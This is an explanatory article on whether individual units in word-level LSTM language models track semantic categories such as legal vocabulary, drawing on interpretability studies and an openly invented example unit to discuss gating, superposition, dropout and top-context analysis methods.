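# Single neurons that follow semantic categories in word-level LSTM language models

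## Word-level LSTM language models and their units

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. For several years in the 2010s, the most common design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network, which reads text one step at a time and carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. In a word-level model, each step is one word. Each layer of the network holds a few hundred of these numbers, and researchers call each position in the set a unit, or neuron. A unit's value changes with every word. Some units appear to reach high values mainly on words from one area of meaning, such as war, food or law, although nobody labeled those areas in the training text.

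Transformers have replaced LSTMs in nearly all large language models, and most studies of LSTM units date from 2015 to 2021. No published study appears to have measured a unit for legal vocabulary in a word-level LSTM, so the legal unit used as the running example here is invented, as are its numbers.

### Predicting the next word

The model uses a fixed vocabulary, typically the 10,000 to 50,000 most frequent words in its training text, and replaces all other words with a single marker for unknown words. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) describes the input encoding as "one-hot". With a vocabulary of K words, word number k becomes a list of K numbers, all zero except for a one in position k. This encoding contains no information about spelling or meaning, so "judge" is no closer to "judges" than to "banana". The first set of weights converts the one-hot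 list into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings.

At the other end, the network turns its last hidden state, the vector $h_t$, into a probability for every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h_t)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h_t)}$$

This is the softmax function. Each word has a list of output weights $u_w$, one for each unit, and the product $u_w \cdot h_t$ is that word's score. The exponentials make all the scores positive, and the division makes them add up to one. If a unit has large positive weights to "court", "verdict" and "plaintiff", a high value in that unit raises the scores of all three words.

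Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word, summed over the text. The loss has no term for semantic categories. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 80 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words.

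### What happens to a unit when the model reads a word

An LSTM layer keeps two vectors. The cell state $c_t$ is its internal memory. The hidden state $h_t$ is what the layer passes on, both to the layer above and to its own next step. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, give the version that most word-level models use. Written out line by line, it is:

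$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current word or, in a higher layer, the hidden state of the layer below. W, U and b are learned weights. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content is kept, and therefore how long a unit can retain information. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

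The invented legal unit might have a cell state of 0.20 just before the model reads "judge". The forget gate is 0.90, which reduces the old value to 0.18. The candidate is 0.90 and the input gate is 0.80, which adds 0.72 and brings the cell state to 0.90. With an output gate of 0.70, the hidden state is 0.70 × tanh(0.90), or about 0.50. At the next word, "then", the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate is 0.05 and the candidate is −0.10, so the cell state falls only slightly, to 0.85. But the output gate drops to 0.10, so the hidden state falls to about 0.07.

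At the same word, an LSTM unit can be active in its cell state and barely active in its hidden state, so it matters which one a study means by "neuron". The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word for a single dimension of the output of any network component, which covers both. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) refers to cells and plots tanh(c), where c is the cell state. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measures changes in the cell state because it holds the long-term memory. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) plots the cell state of individual units over the course of a sentence, but uses hidden states to predict the depth of the sentence's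 grammatical structure. If a unit stored legal context for twenty words but output it only before a likely legal word, its cell state would look active throughout and its hidden state only at the end.

### The usual models and corpora

Three corpora recur in this work. The Penn Treebank consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) introduced WikiText-2 in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, using Wikipedia articles that editors had rated as good or better. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, extracted a much larger sample of Wikipedia to test whether LSTMs learn grammar.

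| Corpus | Training words | Vocabulary | Unknown words | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 929,590 | 10,000 | 4.8% of the text | Running text |
| WikiText-2 | 2,088,628 | 33,278 | 2.6% of the text | 600 whole articles |
| Wikipedia sample of Gulordava and colleagues | About 80 million | 50,000 | At most 5% of any sentence | Sentences in random order |

How the text is prepared limits what a unit can follow. The standard version of the Penn Treebank is all lower case, with no punctuation and with every number replaced by the letter N. The name Bill and a bill before Congress therefore share one vocabulary entry. Merity and colleagues point out that two thirds of the WikiText-2 vocabulary lies beyond the Penn Treebank's cut-off of 10,000 words. That cut-off presumably excludes many specialised legal terms, and a unit cannot respond to "estoppel" if the unknown-word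 marker always replaces it in the model's input.

The models are more alike than their corpora. The "medium" Penn Treebank model of Zaremba and colleagues has two layers of 650 units and reached a perplexity of 82.7 on test text. Merity and colleagues report a perplexity of 96.3 on WikiText-2 for an LSTM with the same number of layers and units. The five best English models of Gulordava and colleagues averaged 52.1. These perplexities can't be used to rank the models, because the texts and vocabularies differ and the last figure excludes unknown words.

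Zaremba and colleagues also popularised a version of dropout that may affect what single units store. At each training step, it sets a random half of the values passed up between layers to zero, but leaves the connections from one word to the next alone. Because any unit's output to the next layer can be dropped, training may favour storing important information in more than one unit.

Researchers have often studied the model that Gulordava and colleagues released. Lakretz and colleagues describe it as having a 650-dimensional embedding, two layers of 650 units each, and an output over 50,000 words. They number the first layer's units from 1 to 650 and the second layer's from 651 to 1,300. Only the second layer feeds the softmax directly, so a first-layer unit that follows legal words could affect the predicted word only through the second layer.

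### Why words rather than characters

Many early studies of single units used character-level models, which read and predict one letter or symbol at a time. Such a model has to learn what the words are. Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained character-level models on text without spaces and found that some cells had specialised in detecting word boundaries. A word-level model doesn't have to learn these boundaries because its input is already split into words.

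A word-level model also does not have to predict spelling. An English word in the Penn Treebank has between five and six letters on average, so a character-level model makes several predictions per word, and most of them only complete a word that is already fairly clear. Karpathy and colleagues attributed 37 percent of the errors of their best model of *War and Peace* to characters that follow a space, a quotation mark or a new line. Those characters mostly begin new words, where meaning can help prediction most.

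Spelling also makes character-level units harder to interpret. A unit that rises on "judge", "judgment" and "judicial" may be following the letters "jud" rather than the words' shared meaning. A word-level model receives the three words as unrelated codes, so any similarity in how it represents them must come from the contexts in which they occur.

Word-level models handle words outside their vocabulary poorly. Hahn and Baroni trained a simple classifier to tell German nouns from verbs. With a word-level model, it was right 97.4 percent of the time on test words that were in the vocabulary. Over all the test words, 92.3 percent of which were not in the vocabulary, accuracy fell to 53.5 percent, hardly better than guessing. A character-level LSTM scored 89.0 percent on the full set. Character-level models can also represent meaning, and the best-known single unit of this kind, which tracks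 the sentiment of a text, comes from one. But word-level models make it much easier to study which words a unit responds to, because each value of the unit belongs to one whole word.

### Word classes in a pattern, quotation marks in a cell

The idea that a next-word predictor might sort words by meaning is older than the LSTM. Elman (1990) generated sentences by filling 15 templates (a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun, for example) from a list of 29 words. He then trained a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in the resulting stream of 27,354 words. After six passes, he froze the weights, recorded the hidden units' activations at every word, averaged them for each of the 29 words and grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated verbs from nouns and, among the nouns, living things from objects, people from animals, and food from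 things that break.

Averaging can produce such groups by itself, as Elman acknowledged, because words of one class follow the same kinds of words. Grouping the individual occurrences without averaging them gave the same tree. Elman also replaced "man" with a made-up word, "zog", without further training, and "zog" took the same place among the other words as "man" had. The code for "zog" was new to the network, so its place could only have come from its context.

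Two things limit what carries over from Elman's network to a legal unit. First, the classes were built into the sentence templates, far more cleanly than they appear in any newspaper. Second, the classes showed up in the pattern across all 150 units, and Elman warned that the value of one unit might mean nothing on its own.

In character-level LSTMs for *War and Peace* and the Linux source code, Karpathy and colleagues found the opposite of Elman's result, though for a different sort of property: individual cells tracked things that a reader could name. One cell's activation started high at the beginning of each line and declined with every character, in effect counting line length. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on in one passage for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. The examples were hand-picked, so they are little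 evidence of how common such cells are. In a word-level LSTM, Ming and colleagues found that nearly every word changed nearly every unit, which is closer to Elman's result.

A quotation-mark cell is also easy to check, because each character in the text is either inside a quotation or outside it. A legal unit can't be checked against a fact like this, because "legal" can mean several things.

### Word, category or topic

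Suppose the invented legal unit reaches its highest values in reports of trials. It might be following particular words, such as "court", whatever they mean in context. It might be following a semantic category, a set of words or word senses related in meaning, such as the terms for courts and legal procedure. Or it might be following the topic of the whole passage, and stay high even on words with no legal meaning. Trial reports contain all three together, so the following invented examples use sentences that separate them and show how an ideal unit of each kind would respond to the last word.

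| Sentence | Unit for the word "court" | Unit for the legal category | Unit for the legal topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge cleared the court | High | High | High |
| She hit the ball across the court | High | Low | Low |
| In a trial report: Both sides addressed the tribunal | Low | High | High |
| In a trial report: The witness asked for water | Low | Low | High |
| In a football report: The striker phoned his lawyer | Low | High | Low |

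A real unit may respond partly to a particular word and partly to something broader. For example, its activation could rise at every "court" and rise further in a trial report.

Ambiguous words are the most useful test because both senses of a word such as "court" enter the network with the same embedding. If a unit in the first layer responds differently to a law court and a tennis court, the difference can only come from the previous hidden and cell states, which depend on earlier words. The model reads from left to right, so later words cannot affect the response. In "The sentence was commuted", the word that settles the meaning of "sentence" comes two words after it. A high value at "sentence" therefore does not show that the unit ignores meaning. A fair test has to put the deciding words first, for example by comparing "The jury convicted him, and the sentence" with "The teacher corrected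 the grammar of the sentence".

Whether a model benefits from remembering a topic across sentences also depends on the order of its training text. Graves notes that the topic of a Wikipedia article can span many thousands of words, and for that reason kept the text in order and preserved the network's memory across long stretches of it. Zaremba and colleagues also processed the Penn Treebank in order and carried the hidden state from each batch of text to the next. Gulordava and colleagues shuffled their sentences. In their training text, a sentence about a trial might precede one about beetles, so their model gained nothing by remembering a legal topic after the sentence ended. If a unit's activation in that model stays high through several sentences of a court report, training did not reward that persistence.

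## Why next-word training might produce a unit for legal vocabulary

Remembering the topic can help a model predict the next word when its training text is in its original order, because words from one area of meaning come in clusters. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) gives an example from a book by Charles Darwin, where "islands" occurs 143 times, with dense clusters in two chapters, while the 82 occurrences of "however" are spread much more evenly.

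Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, extended this observation from single words to areas of meaning. They replaced the words of 28 literary and scientific texts with ready-made embeddings and found the 20 directions along which each text's embeddings varied most. They then marked the 5 percent of words that lay furthest along each direction and measured how uneven the gaps between marked words were. For all 20 directions in all 28 texts, the gaps were more uneven than in a shuffled version of the same text. A direction found this way need not match a category as clearly defined as law.

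### What the topic is worth to a predictor

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, explain why clustering makes the topic useful. If word order did not matter, the best prediction of the next word would be an average over possible topics θ:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int P(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,d\theta$$

The first factor is how likely the next word is, given the topic, and the second is how likely the topic is, given the words so far. Word order also matters in real text, so the equation describes only the part of prediction that depends on topic.

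Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of articles are about law, and that "verdict" makes up 1 in 1,000 words in those articles but 1 in 100,000 elsewhere. At the start of an article, the probability of "verdict" is about 6 in 100,000. If "plaintiff" is 100 times as frequent in legal articles as in others, a single "plaintiff" raises the probability that the article is legal from 5 to 84 percent. The probability of "verdict" then rises to about 84 in 100,000, or 14 times its starting value. On a logarithmic scale, each further word adds to or subtracts from the evidence for law. One running total would therefore be enough to track this evidence, and an LSTM unit's cell state can hold one.

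Several groups gave a recurrent network the topic as an extra input to test whether it improved prediction. In *TopicRNN* (2016), the topics came from latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur in the same documents. Adding them lowered test perplexity from 225.0 to 187.4 for a plain recurrent network with 10 units, and from 142.1 to 126.4 for one with 100 units. The gain shrank from 17 to 11 percent, perhaps because the larger network already tracked some of the topic. *Topically Driven Neural Language Model* (2017) and *Contextual LSTM (CLSTM) models for Large scale NLP tasks* (2016) also report gains for LSTMs, so without the extra input those LSTMs had not extracted everything useful about the topic from the words alone.

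LSTM language models extract some information about topic. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, found that LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 used about 200 words of context. Shuffling words that were more than 50 places back had almost no effect on the loss, but replacing them with random words raised it. At that distance the model was using which words had occurred but not their order, which is enough to estimate a topic. This doesn't show that a single unit encodes the estimate. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with transformers, recovered topics with a linear classifier that read the whole vector.

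### What one unit adds to a word's score

Unit j of the top layer adds $u_{w,j}\,h_{t,j}$ to the score of a word w, where $u_{w,j}$ is the unit's output weight to that word and $h_{t,j}$ is its hidden value. Suppose the invented legal unit is in the top layer, with a hidden value of 0.8 and an output weight of 2.0 to "court". It then adds 1.6 to the score of "court". Because the softmax exponentiates scores, this multiplies the odds of "court" against any word to which the unit has zero weight by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, compared with a hidden value of zero.

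The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. If all other words have zero weight, a probability of 0.1 percent for "court" becomes about 0.5 percent, and a probability of 50 percent becomes 83 percent. The unit does less to separate legal words from each other. If its weight to "verdict" is 1.0, it multiplies the odds of "court" against "verdict" by only $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2. Because a hidden value always lies between −1 and 1, a weight of 2.0 can multiply the odds by at most $e^2$, about 7.4.

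Training can build such a unit without any labels. If the actual next word is y, the loss L at that word changes with the unit's hidden value as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{t,j}} = \sum_w P(w)\,u_{w,j} - u_{y,j}$$

When "court" comes next and a unit's weight to "court" is above its average weight to the words the model expected, a higher hidden value would have lowered the loss. Training then adjusts the gates to produce a higher value in similar contexts. It also increases the weight to "court" from any unit whose hidden value was already positive. A small accidental link between one unit and trial reports can grow this way. But the same equations apply to a combination of units, so they don't explain why the link would form in one unit rather than across several.

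### How long a unit can hold a topic

If the forget gate has a constant value f and nothing new enters the cell state, the old content shrinks to $f^n$ of its size after n words. The half-life is the n at which $f^n$ equals one half:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln f}$$

| Forget gate | Half-life in words | Left after 21 words, about one Penn Treebank sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Almost nothing |
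| 0.9 | 6.6 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 81% |

When a forget gate is close to 1, small differences in its value greatly change how long the cell keeps information. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, derive the same exponential decay but describe it by the time a value takes to shrink to 37 percent, which is 1.44 half-lives. Their derivation assumes that no input arrives after the starting point and that the hidden state doesn't feed back into the gates. Neither assumption holds while a model processes text, so the formula only roughly describes a real unit.

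A legal unit may not need a long half-life to stay active through a whole trial report, because legal words keep appearing in the report. If the forget gate is 0.9 and every tenth word is a legal word that adds 0.72 to the cell state, the cell state settles into a cycle between about 0.39 and 1.11. It stays well above zero even though its half-life is under seven words, which is shorter than a typical sentence.

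### Why the topic might settle on a single unit

A layer of 650 units can be treated as a 650-dimensional space with one axis per unit. The legal topic could lie along one axis or along a direction that mixes many units. For some vectors in a network, the difference is arbitrary. For example, rotating a model's final hidden states and applying the matching rotation to the output weights would leave every word's score unchanged, but each unit would then hold a mixture of the old units' values.

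The next-word objective alone does not determine which of these versions a network learns. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analysed a simplified model in which training can set the vector for each context freely. Distinctions such as animal against plant appeared as directions among the vectors, and the strongest formed first. But the objective determined the vectors only up to a rotation, so it did not place any distinction on a particular unit.

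In an LSTM, the gates remove this freedom because they multiply the state unit by unit. For example, a cell state might have two units, one with a forget gate of 0.99 and one with a forget gate of 0.5. If the first unit stores the legal topic at a value of 1, about 0.90 remains after ten words, and the second unit can store something brief, such as the previous word. If the stored content is rotated by 45 degrees but the gates stay the same, the topic starts as 0.71 in each unit. After ten words, the first unit still has 0.64 and the second has almost nothing. Reading along the direction in which the topic was stored then gives only 0.45, and reading along the previous word's direction gives a false signal of the same size from the topic.

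*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes "privileged" when something in the architecture makes them special in this way. The paper stresses that this encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will. An obvious exception in an LSTM is that a topic can be spread across units whose forget gates always have similar values without being distorted much, at least in the cell state.

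The training algorithm may be a second source of special axes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, made copies of a transformer that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside their attention heads. The copies continued to compute the same function under ordinary gradient descent. Under Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, their functions diverged from the first step. This shows that Adam's result depends on the axes, but not that Adam aligns any of them with a nameable category.

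Even privileged axes need not represent the same things in every model. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that image networks could not recover through retraining after their early layers were randomly rotated, so the axes mattered. Yet networks trained from different random starting points did not develop matching units. If that also holds for LSTMs, a legal unit found in one model might have no close counterpart in another.

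### Units that count

The best direct evidence that single LSTM units behave in an orderly way comes from Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*. They trained a one-layer word-level LSTM with 1,000 units on raw Penn Treebank text. The update to the cell state, $i_t \odot g_t$, was usually close to −1, 0 or 1, and the forget gates were usually close to 0 or 1, more often 1. As a result, cell states clustered around whole numbers. The exact values of the updates seemed to matter little, because after they were rounded to −1, 0 or 1, the list of words most similar to "her" still began with "his", "my", "the" and "its".

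Such a unit can work as a counter. A legal counter would add 1 at each legal word, ignore other words, and keep its total until the forget gate dropped to 0. This total would be close to the running total of evidence needed to estimate the topic. The half-life formula would be misleading for such a counter. If the forget gate is 1 for nineteen words and 0 at the twentieth, its average is 0.95, which the formula converts to a half-life of 13.5 words, even though the unit keeps its full total until the twentieth word resets it.

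The counts that Shibata and colleagues could identify were grammatical, however, and most were not tracked by a single unit. When they added plain brackets around phrases in the training text, the cell state of one unit correlated with nesting depth at 0.998. When the brackets also carried labels for the type of phrase, no single unit followed the depth of one type so closely. It took 51 units to decide with 99 percent accuracy whether a word was inside a verb phrase. With 12 units, accuracy fell to 87 percent, compared with about 70 percent for guessing. Legal vocabulary has no brackets or labels in the text, so there is little reason to expect it to be concentrated in fewer units.

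### Reasons to expect the topic to be spread out

A layer of 650 units has to represent grammar, recent words and a wide range of topics. Superposition is one way to fit in more features than there are units, by storing them along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks represented the two most important along separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the networks stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

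In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an exact calculation for the simplest case, in which two features share one unit. Suppose that law and cookery each appear in 5 percent of passages, independently of each other. The unit is at 1 for law, −1 for cookery and 0 for neither. If positive values are read as law and negative values as cookery, the reading is wrong only when both topics are present and cancel out, which happens in 0.25 percent of passages. Each of these passages counts as two errors, one for each topic, so the total error is 0.5 percent. Reserving the unit for law and ignoring cookery would give an error of 5 percent.

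The output of an LSTM suits this arrangement because hidden values can be positive or negative. If a unit has weights of 2.0 to "court" and −2.0 to "oven", a hidden value of 0.8 multiplies the odds of "court" by about five and divides the odds of "oven" by the same factor. In a trial report, lowering the odds of "oven" barely hurts prediction, because the word was already unlikely.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that features that never occur together are well suited to superposition, while small trained networks seem to avoid overlapping features that often occur together. Law and cookery would then be better candidates for sharing a unit than law and policing. Rarity can also favor sharing. In a simplified model from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), sharing can become the best solution when a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much it is concentrated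 in rare large values, is above 3. A feature that is simply on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21 percent of the time, and most topics in a newspaper or an encyclopedia are rarer than that.

Mixed units can form because a network lacks room, but they can also form when it has units to spare. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical work in which two features start on the same unit because of the random initial weights and stay there. In the toy networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), though, wider layers did have more units devoted to one feature.

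Dropout can strongly favour using several units for one topic. Suppose again that legal context should add 1.6 to the score of "court". If dropout removes half of the units and doubles the rest to compensate, a single legal unit adds either 0 or 3.2. Sixteen units that normally add 0.1 each also give 1.6 on average, but the typical deviation from that average falls from 1.6 to 0.4. The softmax depends only on the sum of the contributions, so the output weights can easily divide the 1.6 among sixteen units. At a hidden value of 0.8, each unit would need a weight of 0.125.

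Redundant copies of a feature leave less room for other features, though. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout cut the effective number of features in small networks by up to half, and suggests that redundant copies are the reason. Those networks solved an artificial logic task, so the size of the effect may be different in language models.

Using several units could also help a model keep track of both recent and distant words. *Slower is Better* (2021) notes that information in an LSTM fades exponentially, while statistical links between words in real text fade more slowly, following a power law. Mahto and colleagues showed mathematically that the right mix of fast and slow units can approximate this power law, and the timescales they measured roughly fitted that mix. A model could therefore have one unit that follows the last few legal words and another that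 follows the article as a whole.

### What each account predicts

| How the model stores the legal topic | Where a unit reaches extreme values | Effect of removing that unit | Recognising legal passages from unit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated unit | Almost only in legal passages | Legal words become much harder to predict, and other words hardly change | One unit does nearly as well as the whole layer |
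| Units shared with other topics | In legal passages and in unrelated ones, perhaps with opposite signs | Words from all the topics on the unit become harder to predict | One unit confuses particular topics, and a combination separates them |
| Many redundant units | In legal passages, but with only moderate selectivity | Little change until many such units are gone | Many units do fairly well, and their average does better |

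All three explanations could apply to the same model. If importance matters as it did in the toy networks, a model trained on court reports might dedicate a unit to law, while one trained on general encyclopedia articles might not. A wider layer should make a dedicated unit more likely, and heavier dropout should make redundant units more likely.

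## Reading the passages that most excite a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit follows is to read the passages in a corpus where its value is highest. If a model had one unit dedicated to law, nearly all of these passages should be legal text. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, call these passages the unit's "top K contexts". They adapted the idea from work on image networks, in which researchers look at the pictures that excite a unit most.

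### From a corpus to a list of passages

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the weights of the trained model and feed it a corpus one word at a time.
2. Record every unit's value at every word. The result is a table with one row per unit and one column per word of the corpus.
3. Sort each row and keep the K highest values, usually between 5 and 20.
4. Print the words that led up to each of those values and look for something they have in common.

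For a layer of 650 units and the WikiText-2 training text, the table would hold about 1.36 billion values, but a program can keep only the top K for each unit as it runs. Twenty contexts amount to about one in every 100,000 word positions in that text.

The list depends partly on whether the researcher ranks passages by cell state or hidden state. The invented legal unit had a cell state of 0.85 at the word "then" but a hidden state of only 0.07, so "then" could appear in a list based on cell states but would be missing from one based on hidden states. The list also depends on how the researcher treats negative values. A unit that reaches 0.8 for law and −0.9 for cookery looks like a cookery unit if the researcher sorts by absolute value, but like a legal unit if they read only the positive end.

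A unit that adds up legal words might have all twenty of its highest values in one long article about a trial. Keeping only the highest value from each article avoids this. The researcher also has to decide how many words of each passage to print. Three words are often enough to recognise a phrase, but rarely enough to recognise the topic of an article.

### Vehicles, food and beaches in photo captions

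Kádár and colleagues applied the method to Imaginet, a network trained on captions from MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs. Imaginet has two recurrent pathways that share their word embeddings. The textual pathway is a language model, which predicts the next word of the caption. The visual pathway reads the whole caption and then predicts a list of numbers that describes the photograph. Both pathways use gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM:

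$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate, as in an LSTM, but a single gate $z_t$ serves as both the input gate and the forget gate. If a unit takes in 10 percent new content, it keeps 90 percent of the old. A GRU has no separate cell state, so each unit has only one value to record.

These are the examples that the paper gives for five units of the language model:

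| What the contexts share | Examples from the top 20 |
|---|---|
| A vehicle or its passengers, then a verb of transport | "other cars driving", "with passengers driving" |
| Places in the open air | "a sandy beach", "a rocky hillside", "a dry river" |
| Food, then "on a" | "tomatoes on a", "broccoli on a" |
| Waiting or being ready | "tennis court waiting", "table and ready" |
| A preposition, "the" and a place | "on the shore", "at the end" |

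The paper describes only the vehicle unit in words, as a template that is partly syntactic and partly semantic. The other descriptions here are interpretations of the example passages.

The food unit is the most informative of the five, because it peaks at "a", two words after the food. It can't be responding to the current word alone, since "a" occurs in captions of every kind. It may help predict a word such as "plate". But the list doesn't include the unit's response at "laptop on a", so it's unclear how much of the response comes from the food and how much from "on a".

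A second analysis also linked grammar and theme. Kádár and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each word's grammatical role from the unit values and the last few words, then looked at the units with the largest weights. Because the classifier already had the words, these units probably carried additional information. One language-model unit predicted objects of prepositions. Its top 20 contexts all consisted of a preposition, a determiner and an object related to the outdoors, as in "on a grass". The preposition varied.

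Some units became active at words from one topic and stayed active until the end of the caption. Another unit's activation rose a little at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". But all of these units belong to the visual pathway, which makes its only prediction after the last word and so has to retain the topic until then. A language model predicts at every word, so it has less need to retain the topic that long.

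To compare the pathways without relying on hand-picked examples, Kádár and colleagues measured mutual information. They sorted each unit's values into 20 bins of equal size and calculated how much the bin, A, and the context, C, reveal about each other:

$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} p(a,c)\,\log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

The score is zero if the context gives no information about the unit's value. They computed it for contexts of one to three words and for the matching sequences of grammatical labels. They then took the median over each pathway's units and divided the language model's median by the visual pathway's. The ratio was much higher for grammatical labels than for words, and the two sets of ratios did not overlap in 5,000 random resamplings. Language-model units therefore had a stronger link to syntax than visual-pathway units did. Scores for words and for labels are not directly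 comparable, so this doesn't mean that language-model units followed grammar more closely than words.

The shared embeddings could have brought visual information into the language model, so Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), the journal version of the paper, added a language model trained on the captions alone. Its scores were very similar to those of the textual pathway. Its unit with the strongest link to three-label sequences peaked in "cookie attached to", "people sitting in" and "purses sitting on", which share a construction but not a topic. Another unit had high activations for "people preparing", "man preparing" and "gets ready". This unit is closer to a semantic category because "preparing" and "ready" are different words with related meanings, although a list of five phrases is weak evidence.

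### Building an input instead of searching for one

A corpus search can find only passages that are already in the corpus. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, instead constructed five-word inputs to maximize a neuron's value. They replaced each word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, fed the network the corresponding mixture of embeddings, and repeatedly adjusted the probabilities to raise the neuron's value.

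Left alone, this process can settle on a blend of many words, which is unlike anything the network met in training. Poerner and colleagues prevented this with a technique known as the Gumbel softmax:

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log q_t + g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ is the current set of probabilities for position t, $g_t$ is random noise, and τ is a "temperature". The procedure gradually lowers τ, which concentrates $p_t$ on a single word. In a new version of Imaginet, inputs built this way produced significantly higher values than the best inputs from the corpus.

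For a neuron that Poerner and colleagues label "race", corpus search returned "finish line at a horse", with a value of 9.45. The constructed input, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", had a value of 13.32 (the misspelling comes from Imaginet's vocabulary). The neuron therefore responded to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, but the corpus search had shown only horse racing.

This "race" neuron, though, is the score that the language model gives to "race" as the next word, not a recurrent unit. The score adds up contributions from the whole hidden layer, so horses and motorbikes could raise it through different units. Poerner and colleagues tested groups of correlated recurrent units rather than individual ones, because a single GRU unit reaches its maximum too easily for the comparison to mean much.

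The same difficulty would probably affect an LSTM's hidden values, which also have a fixed maximum. Still, the method could expose a second topic that a corpus search had missed. But the inputs aren't sentences, so a high value shows what can excite a neuron, not what does so in ordinary text.

### Starting from a passage

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) reversed the search in *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool that starts from a passage rather than a unit. The user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the tool lists the units whose values stay above the threshold throughout. It then finds other stretches of the corpus in which the same units are above the threshold. The user can also require the units to fall below the threshold at the end of the stretch. The tool accepts either cell states or hidden states, and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with.

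They tried it on a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on the Penn Treebank. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, most of them about something else, and selecting "has invited", the beginning of a verb phrase, returned verb phrases. They then recorded which units were on for every multi-word phrase in a labelled part of the corpus. These patterns largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

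The patterns involve many units. Strobelt and colleagues report that they could rarely interpret a single unit in models trained on text, except for units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. But in an LSTM trained on the chords of pop and rock songs, single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues attribute the difference to the music's more regular long-term structure.

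The text case study looked for grammar rather than topics. Someone who selected "the jury convicted him" to find legal units might well get back "the team defeated him", because the selected units could be tracking sentence structure. A fairer search would select several legal passages with different grammar and keep only the units active in all of them.

### No reported legal unit

No published paper, thesis or blog post appears to report a unit for legal, governmental or institutional vocabulary in a word-level LSTM language model. The closest reports cover other vocabulary, other kinds of model or the whole hidden state.

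*Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence* (Qian, Qiu and Huang, 2016) is a broad survey of single units in word-level LSTMs trained on text in many languages. The units it describes respond mainly to function words: determiners, pronouns, prepositions and auxiliary verbs. One English unit responded strongly to words such as "a", even in shuffled sentences. Another was active at ordinary prepositions but not at those that belonged to a verb, such as "over" in "spill over", so it distinguished two uses of the same word. The models had only 64 units per layer, which may have left little room for units that follow topics.

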